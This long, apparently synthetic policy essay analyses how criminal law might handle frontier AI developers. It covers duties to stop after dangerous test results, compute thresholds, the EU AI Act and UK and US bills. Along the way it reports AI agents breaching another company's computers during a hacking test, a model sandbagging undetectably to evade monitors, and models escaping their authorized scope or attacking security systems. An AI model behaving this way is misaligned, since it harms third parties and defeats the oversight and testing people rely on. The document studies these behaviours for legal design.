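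The developer that began the planned model with a 20 percent forecast crossed the legal line on day 61 without noticing, and learned on day 90 that the model completed 58 percent of the network attacks. By day 90 it has committed no offense, and its forecast is irrelevant to the charge. If it then has one day to report and three to stop, an executive who has read the test result and approves the sale of the model on day 95 is guilty, regardless of what that executive could have predicted before training. The developer still doesn't know in advance whether it will be allowed to use a model that costs about $34 million in chip time, but that is a business risk, like the risk that a new drug will fail its safety trials.

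A duty to stop after finding a dangerous capability needs some exceptions. The developer has to store the weights securely as evidence, and safety testers have to run the model. A hospital that relies on the model may need a few days to switch to something else.

Knowledge is harder to prove in a company because, as with forecasts, the director who approves a release may never have seen the testers' result. The statute could require testers to send every result that shows a dangerous capability to a named executive the same day, so that the company cannot keep its decision-makers ignorant.

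### When OpenAI found out about Astra

OpenAI took nearly four weeks to decide what its model GPT-6 Astra could do. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels of hacking capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks that exploit those flaws. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

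| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded, after several days of tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical |
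| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its advanced hacking abilities restricted |

The first two entries come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the restart and the Critical decision.

If the crime depended on OpenAI's formal decision, the duty to stop would have begun on 1 September, four days after the big run restarted. The company would also control the date, because under its framework an internal safety group that receives worrying results can ask for more research, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Executives who faced prison after a formal finding would be tempted to put off that finding by doing more research.

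If "cannot rule out" were enough to trigger the duty, the duty would have begun on 6 August. But a developer cannot rule out any capability in a model it has not tested, so that standard would cover nearly every new model. It is reasonable to require a report and more tests on that basis, but the standard is too broad to justify a prison sentence.

A score fixed in advance would be a better trigger for the duty. In its framework, OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds", which are test results chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a statute prescribed the test and the score, the duty would begin when the developer learned that its model had reached that score, however the developer classified the model.

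Even the formal finding was open to dispute. In one trial described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no advice. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual defenses, and needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, and none of the seven hardest.

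These results do not contradict each other, since the targets and conditions differed. But a defense lawyer would ask whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems. A company can err on the side of caution, but a criminal court has to resolve such doubts in favor of the accused, so a statute would need to specify which targets the model must defeat and how many.

American product-safety law suggests how to handle the weeks when a developer is unsure whether it has found a dangerous capability. A company normally has up to ten working days to investigate a possible defect. If it finds a dangerous one, it must report it immediately, which the regulator interprets as within 24 hours. Deliberately failing to report can be a crime. In 2023, a jury convicted two executives of the appliance company Gree USA for failing to report that its dehumidifiers could catch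 fire.

An AI statute could similarly require the developer to report and isolate a model as soon as the model reaches the preset score or the developer decides it cannot rule out the capability. The agency would then have 14 days to confirm or reject the finding, and in that time the developer could continue only safety work. For Astra, that period would have ended on 20 August. If the agency had confirmed the finding, restarting the large run on 28 August without permission could have been a crime.

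That run raises another drafting problem. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, and a duty to stop work on "the model" might not cover a later version. The statute should include any model the developer produces by further training the weights it tested.

### Whether safeguards should be enough

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The company announced new controls on 7 August and paused only the work on Astra that did not meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* links that pause to the Hugging Face attack, so it was not simply a response to the finding about Astra.

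OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August it still described that update as future work. A prosecutor enforcing the framework as law might argue that OpenAI had continued before its standards were ready. OpenAI could answer that the framework required it to specify safeguards, and that listing them in a blog post was enough.

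An earlier version of the rule, in OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed further development only if a model scored "high" or below after mitigation. Because that score counted safeguards, the same weights could be Critical without them and High with them, which makes it hard to say what the developer has found. It would be clearer to base the finding on the model without its safeguards, and then decide separately whether the safeguards justify letting the developer continue.

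Different safeguards also address different dangers. Refusals protect against misuse by customers, but someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing. To protect against theft, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions and restricted access to them. It also monitored the model's reasoning and actions in case the model attacked something on its own initiative.

The standard release refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing sample exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards, such as automatic classifiers and extra restrictions on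 suspicious accounts, so getting past the refusals would not guarantee a successful attack. A court therefore could not judge the safeguards by the refusal rate alone.

If the statute banned all continued use, these precautions could reduce OpenAI's sentence but would not excuse the release. If it banned continuing without adequate safeguards, the release might be lawful, depending on who decides what is adequate. OpenAI's leadership decided, perhaps correctly, that its own safeguards were sufficient, but a criminal law that accepted management's opinion as a defense would hardly restrain management. An agency should decide instead, by a fixed deadline. Allowing restricted use makes sense for a model that can hack, because defenders also need to practice hacking. It makes less sense for a model that could overpower a government, because nobody could have much confidence in any safeguard against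 it.

OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The problem was how the model tended to behave rather than how capable it was. By contrast, the original Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in a test designed to tempt it to, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to in 56 percent of runs.

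A law that lists only abilities would ignore this difference. The statute could also list behavior, such as repeatedly evading security restrictions, among its findings. It should cover more than release, because a company that shelves a product can keep training it and using it internally.

Companies may be less willing to stop if their competitors continue. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it reduce safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A statute would at least bind every developer in the same country.

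Sanders' office presents his bill as a way to hold the companies to such promises. But the companies mostly promised to stop until safeguards were ready, while the bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill's new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence, which sounds closer to the companies' original idea.

### Daily offenses and emergency orders in Britain

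Under ControlAI's UK draft, an offense recurs each day the activity continues, so a company can face an extra daily fine of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. At the maximum rates, the daily fines would take two years to equal the main fine of up to 10 percent of annual turnover, so the threat of life imprisonment for individuals probably matters more.

These daily offenses still require proof that the person was intentionally or recklessly developing a superintelligence, or pursuing one of the listed research goals. The draft's emergency directions are closer to an offense of continuing after a finding. The Home Secretary can give one when a precursor skill, such as independent hacking, has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. The Home Secretary can order the developer to stop for up to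 six months, and can renew the order after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison.

Two years in prison seems much more proportionate to this conduct than life. The direction also gives the developer excellent notice, because it must state the evidence and the activities it covers. The draft's weakness is that it doesn't expressly require developers to tell the Home Secretary about worrying test results. Cloud companies must report suspected offenses, but they may know nothing about their customers' tests.

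ControlAI's draft instead would require the government to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidents. Only people who show that they took the prescribed precautions would benefit. A developer that skipped a precaution and then discovered that its model was dangerous would still have a reason not to report it.

In the United States, a duty to report could also conflict with the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, which protects individuals but not companies. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because registering it would have exposed the owner to prosecution. The problem is smaller if making the model was lawful, which is a good reason not to combine a reporting duty with a broad crime of producing dangerous models.

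### The AI Kill Switch Act

Disobeying a government order is also the central wrong in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The draft that Lieu published would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident.

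The bill's penalties are civil, so no executive would face prison under it. A company could pay up to $2 million for each day it broke the law, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, the maximum emergency-order penalty would cost a fifth of its revenue until it complied.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Requiring the company to obey first is reasonable when a model may be causing harm, but only if the court acts quickly, because a mistaken shutdown could disrupt thousands of businesses.

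The finding about Astra on 7 August would not have allowed the Secretary to issue an order, because the bill requires an actual incident. An incident occurs when a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, conceals its abilities from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. The incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

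That exclusion may cover the event that prompted the bill. Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), and OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. The government could argue that the agents left the structured test when they attacked another company's computers. The sponsors could settle the question by excluding only what happens inside the controlled test environment.

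The bill is also narrower than an offense of continuing to train. It covers only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a secret laboratory with no product would be exempt. It also applies only if the model used more than $100 million worth of computing, roughly three times what the planned model would cost to train at the 2024 prices used earlier. The actions listed in the bill, such as stopping the model from answering users, do not specifically include stopping training.

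### Duties that already exist

California, New York and the EU have laws that require developers to report some incidents:

| Law | What the developer must report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Civil penalty of $1 million per violation |
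| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Civil penalty of $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents without undue delay | Administrative fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

None of these duties carries a prison sentence. The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the planned model is too small for either, though EU law would cover it. A reporting bill in Congress went to a House committee in June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

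A test that shows a dangerous ability is usually not an incident under these laws, because nothing has gone wrong yet. California comes closest to requiring a report of such a result. The largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but normally only every three months, which is longer than the planned model takes to train.

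EU law comes closest to imposing a duty to stop, because the European Commission can require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice goes further, because companies that sign it commit to proceed with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. A criminal law could give a regulator the Commission's power to order a withdrawal, and reserve prison for individuals who knowingly defy the order.

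### Developers that do not test

If the crime begins only when a developer finds a dangerous capability, a developer can avoid liability by not testing for one. The doctrine of willful blindness would help prosecutors only against a developer that already strongly suspected its model had such a capability, so the statute needs a separate duty to test.

Testing policies tend to leave the timing to the developer. A policy text published by METR commits a developer to testing during development, before release and afterwards, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states only that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life. The law could require a test each time the developer completes another tenth of the planned training compute, after any fine-tuning likely to affect a listed skill, and before any release. Basing the schedule on compute rather than dates prevents a developer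 from adding chips to fit more training between tests.

The developer would then test the planned model every seven days, and would probably find out on day 63, rather than day 90, that the model had crossed the line on day 61. Ten rounds of 1,000 attempts, at a million tokens each, would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or less than 0.02 percent of the training compute. Experts' time, secure test networks and training the model to stop refusing would cost more than the computing.

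The tests have to include enough attempts to avoid false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent has about an 18 percent chance of scoring at least 50 percent on 100 attempts, but less than a one in 1,000 chance of doing so on 1,000 attempts. The developer could isolate the model after one positive result, but a criminal charge should require a second test to confirm that result.

A company could still comply by testing badly. The agency should therefore choose the tests, and outside testers should repeat a sample of them. Even good tests can miss an ability, and OpenAI's framework treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. A developer whose model passed all its tests should have a defense until the developer learns of new evidence of a dangerous ability.

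Deliberate underperformance by the model is a harder problem. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to evade the monitors. Scheduled tests would be much less useful if future models did this without being told to. The framework proposes finding testing methods that overcome the problem, or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

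A developer that misses a test should be fined and ordered to stop until it has done the test. Faking a result deserves a prison term, because it hides the danger from people who could have acted on it. ControlAI's draft already sets a two-year maximum for giving false information to conceal something from the government, although that offense covers only information supplied under the draft's monitoring and precaution rules.

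### Models that are dangerous before anyone knows

An offense that applies only once a developer knows of a dangerous capability cannot punish harm the model does before then. According to Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face breach, so even a perfect duty to stop after discovery would not have prevented it.

Testing during training can give earlier warning if the law sets a second, lower threshold. Suppose the developer must report and isolate the planned model once it completes 30 percent of the network attacks. It scored 29 percent on day 35. If it improved steadily after that, it would score about 35 percent on the next weekly test, on day 42. The duty would begin that day, 19 days before the model crossed the criminal line. A sudden jump between tests could remove that warning, so a law might require more frequent tests as the score rises.

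The tests can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI has since used a version of ExploitGym, the benchmark involved, that runs entirely offline. The law should require such isolation from the first test, before the developer knows whether it is needed.

Live monitoring can shorten the delay further. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI said it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. An hour is far better than two weeks, but a fast program can do a lot of damage in that time, and a monitor may fail to detect the activity.

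If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year after a model's weights are published, the developer can stop distributing them but cannot recall the copies already downloaded. The law should therefore require the most demanding tests before publication, including attempts to fine-tune dangerous abilities into the model.

An imperfect warning that a model can hack may still let the developer limit the damage. A duty to stop would do little good if the first test of a superintelligence showed that it could overpower the people trying to stop it. A law against that danger also has to apply before the test, perhaps by requiring permission for training that uses more than a certain amount of compute.

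## Definitions that combine compute and capability

A law can both require a permit for large training runs and impose a duty to stop after a dangerous test result. The crime would then be a hybrid offense, defined by both compute and capability. Drafters can combine the two in at least five ways, which lead to quite different convictions.

### Five designs

A law can base the crime on both compute and capability. For example, a developer could be guilty only if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and the model could complete at least half of the 20-step network attacks in the test. The European Commission uses a civil version of this approach to decide which models are "general-purpose". It looks for more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets only the compute condition.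 A speech transcriber trained with the same compute meets both, but the Commission would still exclude it because it does only one kind of task. The Commission treats the two conditions only as an indication because it did not think anyone could precisely list the abilities that make a model general-purpose.

A law can also forbid training that meets either the compute condition or the capability condition. Sanders and Casar's bill would do this during its pause, when it would forbid both training with at least 10²⁵ operations and building a superintelligence with any amount of compute.

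In a third design, the court presumes from the amount of compute used in training that the model has the prohibited capability, unless the developer shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act contains a similar presumption, although it leads to safety duties rather than criminal punishment.

A law can also use compute to determine who needs a license or has to run a test, and use the test result to determine what the developer may do next. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes two American proposals of this type. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required registration and benchmark tests for smaller models, and a safety plan and a permit for larger ones. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have used a compute threshold to require notice of development, an evaluation and a license before release. A criminal version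 would need separate offenses for training without a license, skipping the test, and continuing after a bad result.

ControlAI's UK draft is the remaining design. It monitors compute, restricts certain skills, requires precautions and bans certain research aims.

### How the EU presumption works

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The European Commission's text of the article, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still has that threshold.

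The developer of the planned model would go through the following steps, which come from the guidelines and the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. Before the large pretraining run begins, the developer estimates the total compute. At 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP the model will cross the line, so the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks and explains how it reached the figure.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, which can include benchmark scores or forecasts of them.
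3. The Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model is over the line, which in this case is nearly five times.
4. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision and lets the developer see the file and respond. The final decision has to give reasons.
5. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the developer hears the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or its information turns out to be wrong.

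The duties still apply while the developer makes these arguments. The developer cannot leave the class by citing its safeguards, because the Commission still considers a well-guarded model a risk. A better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. That standard rises as other companies' models improve, so the planned model could fall out of the class without changing.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of users, according to the copy kept by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users have access. Designation is useful because people may understand a model's full abilities better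 after its release, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* explains. The duties start when the Commission informs the developer, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

This system has a gap for small models. Article 51 puts a model in the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But under the guidelines, the developer of a small original model currently has no duty to notify anyone, so the developer could owe safety duties without realizing it. Designation would settle whether a model is in the class, but only for general-purpose models. A small program that only designs toxic molecules would probably fall outside this part of the Act.

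*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) considers how to identify such capabilities directly. A reliable method would reduce the need for the presumption.

### What a criminal court may presume

The EU presumption would need large changes before it could support a prison sentence. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond with evidence, according to a 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex. A person on trial has much stronger protection, because the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. If a criminal law copied the EU rule, the developer of a harmless large model would have to prove that the model lacks the relevant ability, and tests that don't find an ability are weak proof that it is absent.

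American courts first ask whether the presumed fact usually follows from the proven one. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), customs officers in Texas had found marijuana in Timothy Leary's car, and a federal statute allowed jurors to infer from his possession that he knew it had been imported illegally. The US Supreme Court rejected that inference, holding that a criminal presumption is valid only if the presumed fact is "more likely than not to flow from the proved fact". Even if most marijuana came from Mexico, most people who possessed it did not necessarily know where theirs came from.

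A year later, in *Turner v. United States*, the US Supreme Court allowed the same inference for heroin. Virtually all heroin in the country was imported, and a dealer like Turner was bound to know of the "high probability" that his was too.

Suppose developers have trained 200 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and 15 of those models can complete half of the network attacks. A presumption that a model above the limit has this ability would be right 7.5 percent of the time, so it would fail the *Leary* test. Congress could raise the limit until most models above it had the ability. Exceeding the higher limit still would not show that a developer knew its model had the ability, and proof of knowledge was the problem in Leary's case.

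The wording of jury instructions also matters. David Sandstrom confessed to killing a woman but denied doing it purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The opinion on FindLaw shows that the Supreme Court unanimously held this instruction unconstitutional. According to LexPlug's *Sandstrom v. Montana*, the problem was that jurors could have thought that they had to find intent, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. If dangerous capability is an element of an AI crime, a judge who told jurors that the law presumes it above 10²⁵ FLOP would make the same mistake.

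A judge can tell jurors that they may infer one fact from another but are free not to. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police had stopped a speeding car in New York and seen two large handguns in a 16-year-old girl's open handbag. Under state law, a gun's presence in a car was presumptive evidence that everyone in the car possessed it. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the three men traveling with her, 5–4, because the judge had made clear that the jury could ignore the presumption and the inference was reasonable on the facts. The Court is stricter about presumptions that jurors must apply, which have to be sound in general, not just in the case at hand.

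A jury could therefore probably consider a model's training compute alongside emails and test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a similar use in civil cases, as one factor in deciding whether a harm was foreseeable. But compute adds little if there is already a convincing test of the model, and without such a test, compute would do little to prove that this model can break into networks.

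Congress could avoid most of these limits by removing capability from the definition of the crime. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require murder defendants to prove extreme emotional disturbance to reduce the crime to manslaughter. Congress could similarly punish anyone who exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP without a permit, but allow a defense for developers who prove their models harmless. This would probably be constitutional, but a long prison sentence would be hard to justify because the offense would still be defined by compute.

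British courts consider whether it is fair to make the accused prove a defense. In the leading case, *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), a man was over the alcohol limit while in charge of a parked car. He had a defense if he could prove there was no likelihood of his driving it. The House of Lords accepted this burden, partly because he was best placed to know what he was going to do. The maximum prison term was three months. In a case decided alongside it, a man accused of belonging to a banned terrorist group faced up to ten years. A majority ruled that he only had to raise some evidence for his defense, and the prosecution would then have to disprove that defense.

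ControlAI's draft is closer to the terrorism case because it allows a life sentence and because developers often don't know what their models can do. A court would probably apply the lighter burden to the draft's presumption of a substantial risk and to its defense for individuals.

### The mix in the UK draft

Clause 4 of ControlAI's draft defines compute as the capacity of AI chips to perform operations, so officials would monitor equipment rather than count the operations in a training run. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary can designate suppliers of that capacity, giving priority to those with a significant national share. A designated supplier must keep a register of who receives capacity, how much and, as far as the supplier knows, what they want it for. Suppliers that fail to do this face a civil penalty.

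An official who saw that the developer had rented 20,000 chips for ten weeks could estimate the planned model's training compute and ask what the run was for. But the official might not find out about the rental, because suppliers only have to report customers that use more than a set proportion of their capacity. If the Home Secretary set that proportion at 5 percent, a supplier with a million chips would not have to report the developer, which uses 2 percent of them, but a supplier with 1,000 chips would have to report a student group using 60. The Home Secretary should also set an absolute amount, which would probably require a change to the clause.

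The precautions in clause 13 apply to developers of any size, although the burden must be proportionate to the risk that their work will improve a precursor skill. This would let the Home Secretary ask more of developers that use more compute. The regulations may also set test scores that count as evidence of a material improvement without being conclusive, much like the inference in *Ulster County*. The government must review the reasoning behind the precautions at least every six months. Clause 20 mistakenly attaches the fine to clause 13(7), which is about those reviews, instead of 13(9), which contains the offense.

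Clause 14 makes it a crime to pursue research aims on the Home Secretary's list. Clause 6 requires that list to include automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of designing, training or testing other AI. The ban covers only systems with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each important stage.

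A developer knows what it has asked its AI to do, so this crime gives better notice than one based on what a finished model turns out to be capable of. Some cases would still be hard to decide. For example, a coding assistant might generate a new training method overnight and try it before any engineer has read the proposal. Nobody approved the method, but it is unclear whether one night's work is substantial or whether the trial was an important stage. The developer could avoid the problem by having an engineer approve every stage, since the clause doesn't require the engineer to understand what they approve. Clause 6 should adopt the stricter rule that Clause 5 applies to precursor skills, under which "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count.

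### Four models under the five designs

In a hypothetical case, two large models are trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and two small ones with 10²⁴. One model of each size completes 58 percent of the network attacks and the other 5 percent. The large dangerous model was supposed to be a general assistant, and a jury would consider its developer reckless. The small dangerous one belongs to a security company, which trained it on network attacks so it could test customers' defenses.

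The limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and no developer has a license. Each tests its finished model and then goes on using it. All except the security company take the precautions in the UK draft. The table gives each developer's crime and when it could have known:

| Design | Large, harmless | Large, dangerous | Small, harmless | Small, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | No crime | Producing a large dangerous model (sure only after testing) | No crime | No crime |
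| Either sufficient | Exceeding the limit (before training) | Exceeding the limit (before training) and producing a dangerous model (sure only after testing) | No crime | Producing a dangerous model (sure only after testing) |
| Presumption from compute | Producing a dangerous model, unless it disproves the capability (unsure until the trial) | Producing a dangerous model (sure only after testing) | No crime | Producing a dangerous model, if prosecutors prove the capability (sure only after testing) |
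| License and test | Training without a license (before training) | Training without a license (before training) and continuing after a bad result (on the day of the result) | No crime | No crime |
| UK draft | Probably no crime | Recklessly risking a superintelligence (unsure until the trial) | Probably no crime | Intentionally improving a precursor skill (before training) |

The presumption is the worst design for the developer of the large harmless model, because a court could convict the developer of producing a danger that does not exist. Under the licensing design, the developer is guilty only of training without a license, which it did do.

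The UK draft treats the small dangerous model more harshly than the large one, although both are equally good at breaking into networks. The security company meant to improve a forbidden skill, whereas the other developer can argue that it took a reasonable risk.

### Whether a hybrid gives fair warning

If the crime requires both conditions, only developers that stay below the compute limit can be certain they aren't committing it. The planned model's developer would still need to forecast whether its model could carry out the attacks, and its 31 percent forecast would be no more useful than before. It could be certain if it stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but so could a developer that had found a way to build a dangerous model with that amount.

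If meeting either condition is a crime, a developer can know in advance whether a run will break the compute limit, but not whether it will commit the capability crime, which applies to every smaller run and to any large run that has a permit. A presumption based on compute makes this worse, because the developer has to predict both what the model will be able to do and whether a court will believe its evidence.

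Under the licensing design, a developer's criminal liability does not depend on predicting what a training run will produce, because the developer can check at the time whether it has a license, whether it has done the test and what the result was. The official who decides whether to license the planned run has to make the prediction instead. A mistake by the official could stop a useful project or allow someone to build a dangerous model.

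An agency will inevitably license some runs that produce forbidden models. If it licenses 100 runs, each with a 5 percent chance of producing one, about five will, which is why the law also needs the duty to stop. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator may impose precautions because of compute alone, but they want the regulator to be able to lift those precautions if tests show they are unnecessary. A criminal law that relied on licenses should allow this too and set a deadline for the decision, or a harmless model could go unused for years.

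The UK draft gives good warning to people who intend to improve a precursor skill, and fairly good warning about precautions and automated research. It gives much less warning to a developer accused of recklessness, who has to guess how a jury will judge the risk.

The licensing design and the one that requires both conditions do not cover small but dangerous models. A legislature could set lower compute limits for particular fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the limit to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower limit may be too high. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute compared with a leading language model, and that in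 some fields no practical compute limit would restrict what people could build.

A better rule would apply the duty to stop to anyone who learns that a model has a listed capability, however little compute went into it. The security company would then have to stop or get permission on the day it saw the 58 percent result. Since small developers might never test, the law could require testing by those that train on specified material, such as records of network attacks. These developers would know before training that they had to test.

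This still leaves out a small general model that becomes dangerous by accident because training methods have improved. Testing every small model would find more of these but would burden thousands of harmless projects. Punishing the developer without requiring a test would bring back the original problem of notice, because the developer might not know that the training was a crime.

### Regulating companies or punishing harmful use

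*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for regulating large AI developers as companies rather than basing laws on the compute or capabilities of individual models. A law could identify these companies by their spending on AI research and development, for example. Much of the risk depends on company behavior that a rule about one model's training run can easily miss, including how a company guards its secrets and uses models it has not released.

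Erben and colleagues do not go that far, but they say some difficulties with compute thresholds illustrate the challenges of a "model-focused" approach. Regulating the company avoids having to decide when a frequently updated model has become a new one.

A company knows what it spends, so it would know clearly whether the rules applied to it. But a spending threshold can miss dangerous projects. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, the chips for the planned model would cost only 3.4 percent of that, and the small security company would spend far less than the threshold. Companies could also avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, unless the law counted them together.

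Being a large company cannot itself be the crime, so the law would still have to forbid certain capabilities or impose duties such as testing. It could require a license based on spending instead of compute, or based on both. California already does something similar by applying its heaviest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

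The other alternative is to punish only people who use AI to cause harm, and not developers, because the same model can help a hospital find weaknesses in its network and help a criminal attack it. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. He thought the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and he warned that smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous.

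Laws against harmful use don't require anyone to forecast what a model will be able to do, and they can apply before any damage is done. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is already a crime to make a tool intending someone to use it for illegal hacking. The developer of a general assistant would not be guilty under such a law, nor would the security company as long as it tested only networks whose owners had agreed.

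A law against deliberate misuse is probably enough for ordinary fraud and hacking, where a society can survive the first offense and punish the offender. It is much less convincing for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because prison does little to deter a person who is willing to die, and a conviction would not undo the deaths. Such a law also works only if there is a user to punish. Nobody appears to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors might have had no one to charge.
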